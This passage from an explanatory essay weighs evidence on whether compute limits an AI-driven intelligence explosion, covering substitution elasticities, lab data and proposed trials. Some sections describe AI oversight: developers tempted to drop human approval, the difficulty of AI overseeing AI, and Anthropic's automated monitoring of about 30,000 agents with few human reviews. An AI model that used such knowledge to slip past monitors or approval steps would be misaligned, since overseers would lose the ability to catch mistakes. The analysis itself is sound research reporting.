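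Davidson doesn't believe the formula. It implies that other sciences would also reach a point beyond which there is no reason to expand research, and he says this has never happened. He also thinks it underestimates how much researchers can improve and speed up experiments. And the constant has to be chosen carefully for labor to matter a great deal up to the level of today's OpenAI and very little beyond it.

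The objection about the constant is strong, since nothing in the formula explains why today's researchers should be right at the point where returns collapse. The comparison with other sciences is weaker. Chan and colleagues point out that economists have tested their models of research against growth rates of a few percent a year, and that the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow a hundredfold. That gave scientists time to develop new instruments, specialties and ways of working together. A limit that lasted only a few months would not show up in that record, but it could take up most of a short explosion. Davidson accepts that the need to run experiments in sequence will slow progress to some extent. He adds that this limit is not affected by a commenter's main argument against a low elasticity, which is that compute has grown far more than labor without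 labor becoming a hard bottleneck.

### Waiting for people to approve

Some research steps have to be done in sequence because people want to check the work before it continues. In a 2026 interview study, *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, one participant called human time "currently a very key constraint on progress" and expected this constraint to disappear once models could judge their own answers. Two others thought that AI systems would easily produce ideas and that the hard part would be telling good ideas from bad ones. If people have to do that sorting, adding automated researchers only increases the number of ideas waiting for review.

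How much an approval delays research depends on whether other work can continue in the meantime. Suppose a developer evaluates every new generation of automated researchers for two weeks before using it. If all research stopped during each evaluation, ten generations would mean twenty weeks of delay. If the previous generation kept working and software efficiency doubled every 11 days, the developer would have about 2.4 times less cognitive labor than without the evaluation. With an elasticity of 1, that would make research about a third slower.

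A manager can let automated researchers try a new research method on 1% of the chips without approving anything in advance, and look at the results later. Approval is more likely to hold up the work when a decision is expensive or hard to reverse, such as starting a full-size training run or giving automated researchers control of the whole experimental budget. A redesign of research methods may need few such decisions, but it would probably need some, and they tend to come one after another.

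Governments might add further steps. Chan and colleagues recommend that policymakers consider requiring independent evaluations before companies use new AI systems internally, and limiting how much capabilities may increase within a given period. Such a limit would directly cap the pace of an explosion, whatever the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute.

Unlike serial depth, delays for human approval are a choice, and a developer in a race has a strong reason to remove them. Removing them would give people fewer chances to notice mistakes when research methods are changing fastest. Chan and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to use AI systems reliably to oversee other AI systems, and that recent generations have become harder to oversee. A developer that drops human approval to adapt within weeks would therefore depend on automated researchers to judge whether their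 own new methods work.

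## How quickly AI laboratories have adapted so far

AI companies have been changing the mix of labor and compute in their research for more than a decade. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and companies bought far more of it per employee. Recently, AI systems have begun to supply some of the labor. Records of these changes could show how easily one input replaces the other, and perhaps how long researchers take to adjust, though neither change resembles a thousandfold jump in labor on a fixed stock of chips.

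### Four companies over a decade

Whitfill and Wu describe their study, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, as the first empirical estimate of the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labor and compute at leading AI companies. They start from the idea that a company tries to do its research as cheaply as possible. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, the company uses more compute per employee, and σ determines how much more:

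ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

Here K is research compute, H the number of employees, w the wage and r the price of compute. If compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, a company with a σ of 0.7 uses five times as much compute per employee, so it spends half as much on compute per employee. A company with a σ of 2 uses a hundred times as much and spends ten times as much. Rising spending on an input that is getting cheaper is therefore the sign of a σ above 1.

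The data are yearly figures for DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, 27 observations in all. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI systems contributed no labor before 2025, and they give each company its own constant. Their regression gives a σ of 2.58, which would mean labor and compute replace each other very easily and there is no compute ceiling.

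They then replace compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which is its research compute divided by the compute of its largest models (times a constant for how well researchers extrapolate from smaller runs). With the size of training runs added to the regression in this way, σ falls to −0.10. σ cannot be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for perfect complements such as left and right shoes. If σ is zero, extra researchers do not speed up research without extra experiments.

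Companies came to spend more on compute relative to wages, and the two models lead to opposite conclusions about how easily compute can replace labor. One model uses the price of a unit of compute, which was falling, so the shift in spending suggests that companies could easily substitute compute for labor. The other uses the price of a near-frontier experiment, which was rising because training runs grew faster than chip prices fell. Spending relatively more on experiments as they got more expensive suggests that companies couldn't do without them.

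| Data and method | σ, raw compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| From 2020 on | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Relative prices predicted from local wages | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu call the results of their checks qualitatively similar, but with the other way of calculating compute prices, the first σ falls below 1, to 0.89. If the weight of compute, α, is 0.5, this σ implies that compute still limits the pace of research, though only at about 325 times today's pace. The estimate from 2020 on has a standard error of 0.67, so it is compatible with a σ anywhere from near zero to almost 3.

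The data are somewhat better for the first model. But if that model were correct, adding the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate, and the estimate changed completely. This counts against the value of 2.58 but doesn't show that the other value is right.

In the paper's theoretical model, if σ is below 1, an explosion can happen only if software progress would accelerate even with a fixed number of human researchers. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible. The model holds research compute fixed and leaves out Davidson's point that better software lets the same chips run more experiments. Whether those extra experiments would help depends on whether near-frontier experiments are necessary.

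### A guess about research compute

No company publishes how much compute it uses for research, so Whitfill and Wu estimated it by dividing Epoch AI's estimates of each company's training compute by three. They used this ratio for every company and every year because The Information had reported it for OpenAI's spending in 2024. But Cunningham and colleagues cite a later Epoch AI estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's 2024 spending on research and development compute went to the final training of released models, so research would have used up to nine times as much compute as training.

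The ratio of research compute to training compute affects the estimate of σ only if it changed over the decade, because a constant ratio changes only the regression's intercept. If research compute grew more slowly than training compute, as Davidson suspects, compute per employee rose less than the data show, and the σ of 2.58 is too high.

The problem is worse for the second model. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments at each company never changes. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make their second estimate badly wrong. With a σ of zero, a company running a fixed number of experiments would also need a fixed number of employees, yet Whitfill and Wu estimate that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic grew two- to threefold a year from 2022 to 2024.

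The same model gives a quite different answer when σ is estimated from rough growth rates. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year while computation gets 1.35 times cheaper and wages stay the same, a near-frontier experiment becomes 3.3 times as expensive each year. If the number of experiments stays fixed, the model implies that staff grows by a factor of 3.3^σ a year. σ is then about 0.6 if staff doubles each year and about 0.9 if it triples. At the 2.3-fold growth that Ho and Whitfill use for OpenAI, σ is 0.7.

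The regression gives −0.10 because it estimates σ only from how companies respond to relative prices. The model also implies that the effect of training compute should equal 1 − σ, but the regression doesn't impose this. The growth-rate calculation uses the same guess about research compute, so its agreement with the manufacturing value of 0.7 is no reason to trust either. The calculation does show that near-frontier experiments can be hard, but not impossible, to replace.

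The other data are also weak. PitchBook's staff numbers include people who sell and operate products. Financial statements give reliable wages only for DeepMind up to 2023 and OpenAI up to 2018. For other years, Whitfill and Wu used job postings and sites such as Glassdoor. They also had to guess which chips each company was using. Since chip prices fell for all four companies at once, the 27 observations contain much less information than 27 independent ones would.

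Cause and effect may also run the other way. Learning to use more compute would make researchers more productive, and companies might pay them more as a result. To avoid this problem, Whitfill and Wu repeated the regression using only the part of relative prices that they could predict from local wages for skilled workers. The results changed little (last row of the table).

### Which horizon the estimate describes

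Yearly data over a decade are mostly evidence about the long run, because the largest differences are between the early years and the late ones. In between, researchers adopted the Transformer, learned to plan large training runs and reorganized their work around those runs, so any estimate from these data includes the effects of these changes.

Even a long record may not show how long the redesign took. Suppose compute gets cheaper at a steady rate and companies' methods always suit the prices of a year earlier. Compute per employee then follows the same path as it would without a lag, but a year later. On a logarithmic graph, both paths are straight lines with the same slope. The regression measures the slope, so it gives the same σ whether companies adapt in a week or in three years.

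Whitfill and Wu's data mostly follow steady trends, and yearly figures would hide any adjustment that took only a few months. An abrupt change would be more informative. When the price of oil jumped in 1973, for example, economists could compare energy use just after the shock with energy use years later.

Over the decade, researchers learned to use far more compute per person, while in an explosion they would have to learn to use far more labor per chip. These two shifts are symmetric in a formula with a constant σ. But extra compute may be much easier to use than a thousand extra colleagues, because a researcher can simply train a larger model.

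### When compute outgrows labor

A commenter below Davidson's note for Forethought argued against a low σ because compute has grown far faster than labor without labor becoming an extreme bottleneck. Someone replied that relative prices also changed enormously. Unless two inputs are perfect complements, companies will use more of the one that gets cheaper, so a rising ratio of compute to labor doesn't by itself show that substitution is easy. Testing that requires comparing the change in the ratio with the change in relative prices, as Whitfill and Wu's regression does.

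The reply is right about the method, but a rough calculation still supports the commenter if one counts raw compute. If computation gets 1.35 times cheaper a year, it gets about 50 times cheaper in 13 years. With a σ of 0.7 and constant wages, compute per researcher would have risen about 15-fold. The commenter's figures for the growth of compute and labor imply that it rose 10,000-fold to 100,000-fold, which requires a σ between 2.4 and 3. That range includes Whitfill and Wu's estimate of 2.58, probably because both calculations describe the same trend.

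Part of the gap may come from measuring labor badly. Davidson points out that better tools, such as laptops, make each researcher more productive, so effective labor may have grown faster than the number of researchers. More importantly, the calculation changes if the scarce input is the number of near-frontier experiments, which has changed far less.

The commenter also objected to the formula with a thought experiment about an AI company that has today's staff but whose only computer is a person with an abacus. Someone at that company could use the constant-elasticity formula, with a σ of 0.71 and equal weights, to reach the absurd conclusion that modern chips would make its progress only about five times as fast. Davidson answered that equal weights would be wrong for such a company, because it would gain almost nothing from another researcher and an enormous amount from another computer.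 He thinks equal weights are roughly right today, since companies pay top researchers very high salaries and those researchers keep asking for more compute.

Another commenter doubted the evidence from salaries. Famous researchers help a company attract investors, so their pay may overstate what they add to research. If so, labor has a smaller weight than Davidson assumes, and the compute ceiling is lower.

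The first commenter described a model consistent with both the history and a low ceiling. More compute always speeds up research, and labor multiplies the result by a factor that has a maximum. As long as developers keep adding compute, progress continues, with no sign that the labor factor is near its maximum. The commenter finds this model somewhat plausible, though it implies that extra labor eventually stops helping when both inputs grow together. Davidson thinks this isn't so strange if very small experiments teach researchers nothing.

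A similar problem affects estimates of the returns to software research. Chan and colleagues warn that because software and compute improved together, estimates of progress from better software may include gains that were possible only because compute grew. There is no record of AI research from a period when compute stayed constant.

### What changed inside laboratories in 2026

Recent changes more closely resemble an intelligence explosion because they add cognitive labor. When OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models, it reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had risen a hundredfold in six months, or doubled about every four weeks. The figure is OpenAI's own measurement, and Cunningham and colleagues cite it as a sign that AI has become much more valuable in research.

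The share must have started below 1%, because it can't exceed 100%. If it rose from 0.2% to 20%, OpenAI moved a fifth of its research compute from other uses within half a year. If it rose from 0.01% to 1%, the change hardly affected its experiments. Either way, the statement shows that a developer can move chips between uses within months, and probably faster.

A company can spend more on AI labor without improving its research method. If AI systems write code that its engineers used to write, the company has substituted one kind of labor for another, but it may still run the same experiments at the same sizes and choose them in the same way. OpenAI's figure is therefore better evidence of how well AI systems replace engineers than of how well thinking replaces experiments.

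Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that, according to an index published by Anthropic, the company's AI model Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development as of August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The index uses a scale by Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to fully autonomous work. At the "leads" level, an AI system can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At the level below, it does large parts of a task under close direction. More than 90% of the work was at one of these two levels or higher, and none was fully autonomous.

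Anthropic compiled the index itself from Slack messages and other internal records. Raj says in *AI is now building AI* that the company plans to bring in independent evaluators to monitor its key metrics. Until they start, nobody outside the company can check how it judged that Claude was leading a task.

The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is far faster than the reorganizations in factories and offices. But the index can't separate the effects of Claude becoming more capable, employees learning to delegate more to it, and the company building tools for running many agents at once. Only the last two are adaptation, and they may have changed how people delegate work more than how experiments produce findings.

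The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the constraint at Anthropic as Claude wrote more code. Anthropic compared the situation to Amdahl's law. In the short run, multiplying one input typically causes work to pile up at the next step.

Anthropic has automated another kind of checking more thoroughly, though it concerns safety and not the quality of research. In August, about 30,000 of its agents were doing research and engineering at any one time. According to Mint, an automated monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out, usually within seconds. A second system flags roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automated review, and people look at about 50 of them. Anthropic has redesigned this procedure so that the number of people needed no longer grows in proportion to the amount of work.

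AI systems have also improved the software that runs them. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously completed several improvements in a larger effort to get more output from the same hardware and cut repeated work by its agents. These gains leave more chips for experiments, but they come from optimizing code, and a developer could make them without changing how it chooses or interprets experiments.

### How much faster research has become

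These changes seem to have had a modest effect on progress so far. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in its August 2026 risk report, considers its research significantly faster because of AI but doesn't yet believe that it has doubled in speed. OpenAI states in its GPT-5.6 safety report that none of the models in that release reaches the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

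Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code as in earlier years. If research consisted only of writing code and of work that AI didn't speed up at all, this would make research less than twice as fast overall, as long as coding had previously taken up less than 57% of the time.

Estimates of the effect on labor alone vary widely. Employees Anthropic surveyed for its report on Claude Mythos Preview put their own productivity gain at about fourfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a best guess, which it describes as low in confidence and precision, that the gain is equivalent to employees working about 1.55 times as fast, or 1.75 times for engineering alone. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, cites earlier METR research on how hard it is to get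 well-calibrated answers from such surveys.

If Redwood is about right, we can't infer σ from experience so far. With α at 0.5, 1.55 times as much labor makes research 1.25 times as fast when σ is 1 and 1.23 times as fast when σ is 0.71. No laboratory could measure its own progress precisely enough to detect that difference. Even 30,000 agents haven't yet added nearly enough labor to test the compute ceiling.

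The calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, which compares the actual gain in research productivity per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index with the gain that self-sustaining acceleration needs, rests on a few rough numbers. Their condition for such an acceleration multiplies the returns to research effort, the extra research effort from one more point on the index, and the number of points gained from better software:

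returns to research × effort per point × points from software > 1

They set the returns to 1, since software efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year. They get 6.5 for the last term from the relationship between compute and capabilities, so each doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. With returns of 1, each doubling takes twice as much research as the one before, so those 4.5 points must at least double the speed of research to keep the pace from falling. This requires each point to raise research productivity by about 15%.

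The actual figure comes from comparing Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 with its first coding agent. The newer model scores 16 points higher. If employees became four times as productive over those 16 points, the gain was about 9% a point, below the 15% threshold. To reach the threshold, they would have had to become more than nine times as productive.

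According to the paper, the fourfold figure is very likely too high. With Redwood's figure of 1.55, the gain is less than 3% a point. Both figures are for labor alone, and research also depends on compute. If compute has a weight of two thirds and σ is 1, four times the labor makes research 1.6 times as fast, and the gain falls from 9% to about 3% a point.

Cunningham and colleagues also list a higher estimate, in which software efficiency, counting everything from data to the tools around a finished model, improves tenfold a year. Using tenfold instead of threefold would double the returns and lower the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% that the survey implies. Slower improvement would raise the threshold. It would be about 18% at the 2.5-fold yearly rate that Gundlach and colleagues found at large scale, and above 40% at their small-scale rate of 1.5-fold.

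The average over 16 points may also hide a recent rise. If all of Redwood's 1.55-fold gain came from the latest three points, labor productivity would have risen by 16% with each point. Cunningham and colleagues believe the true figure has been increasing and don't rule out that it will soon cross the threshold. Two of them describe the calibration in a later note for METR as "very loose" and a first draft.

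The calibration has no separate term for adaptation. If labor and compute substitute poorly for each other, the gain per point would fall as experiments became the bottleneck, and better research methods would slow that fall. One could separate these two effects by tracking research speed while a laboratory uses the same AI model for several months after its release. If research kept getting faster, the gain would have to come from people and agents learning to use the model better. No laboratory seems to have published such a comparison.

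### What an experiment would have to look like

Several economists want to replace these indirect estimates with experiments. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and recording how much each achieves. They also want researchers to test how well algorithms that work in small training runs carry over to large ones, though few organizations have enough compute for the largest tests. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories randomly vary both labor and compute across teams. Because this is expensive, they suggest AI systems could stand in for the human researchers. Whitfill and Wu also plan randomized trials to measure σ.

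The cheapest proposal is to survey managers on how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. This could show which input managers value more, but it couldn't determine σ. With α at 0.5, doubling labor raises the pace by 41% if σ is 1 and by 38% if σ is 0.71, and no manager can guess accurately enough to tell these apart. The inputs have to change much more before the two values of σ give clearly different results. With sixteen times the labor, the pace rises 4-fold if σ is 1 and 2.8-fold if σ is 0.71.

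A trial that lasts a few weeks would measure the short-run elasticity, since teams would mostly use the methods they already know and would have little reason to redesign them. Suppose a team with sixteen times the usual labor could raise its pace from 2.8 to 4 by stopping ordinary research for four weeks to redesign its methods. It would need another nine weeks to make up for the lost progress, so in a trial shorter than 13 weeks it would get a better result by keeping its existing methods.

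The number of teams in an experiment matters as much as its length. Suppose experimenters measure each team's pace at the start and end, and compare teams that have sixteen times the labor with ordinary teams. The larger teams start at 2.8 times the ordinary pace and gradually approach 4 times. Suppose also that equally equipped teams differ by about 50% in each measurement, an invented but reasonable figure. The table gives the number of teams needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the 5% significance level. Adaptation time is the time teams take to complete nearly two thirds of the adjustment.

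| Adaptation time | Trial of 4 weeks | Trial of 6 months | Trial of 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 80 | 60 | 60 |
| 6 months | 2,900 | 150 | 80 |
| 2 years | 41,000 | 1,200 | 380 |

Within a month, a trial with 80 teams in each group could therefore confirm Davidson's expectation that adaptation takes days or weeks, provided that the teams had a reason to adapt. If it found nothing, the experimenters would know only that adaptation takes longer than a few weeks. They would need hundreds of teams and most of a year to distinguish an adaptation time of six months from one of two years.

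The trial is feasible if the experiments are small. With two groups of 150 teams and eight chips per team, as in the NanoGPT speedrun, it would occupy 2,400 chips, less than 1% of the 400,000 that Lambert counted at Meta. If an ordinary team is one agent and a large one sixteen, it would also need 2,550 agents, fewer than a tenth of the number Anthropic runs. The trial would be impractical with near-frontier experiments, because a developer that can run 900 of them a year would use them all by giving each team three, leaving none for its own research.

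Easy improvements also run out during a trial. Larger teams would find them sooner, so their pace could fall even while their methods were getting better. Experimenters could give all teams a new problem every few weeks, or add a group that has sixteen times the labor but must keep the original procedure for choosing, sizing and analyzing its experiments. The difference in pace between that group and the one free to change its methods would measure adaptation directly. AI agents suit this design better than people do, because experimenters can erase what the agents have learned and restart them with the same written instructions.

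The trial's results might not hold for better agents. Agents that mostly adjust settings would probably be slow to invent research methods, while later systems could be much faster. A laboratory would have to repeat the trial with each generation of agents, and the trend across generations might be more useful than any single result.

Laboratories could publish relevant data without running trials. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose indicators that include the share of research spending that goes to capital. Cunningham and colleagues want laboratories to publish their spending on people, data, experiments and running AI researchers, and found no public data on the last of these. Evidence about the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies", according to CSET's *When AI Builds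 AI*. Monthly figures on AI labor and on the number and size of experiments would show whether laboratories were changing their methods as AI labor grew or only running more agents with the old ones.
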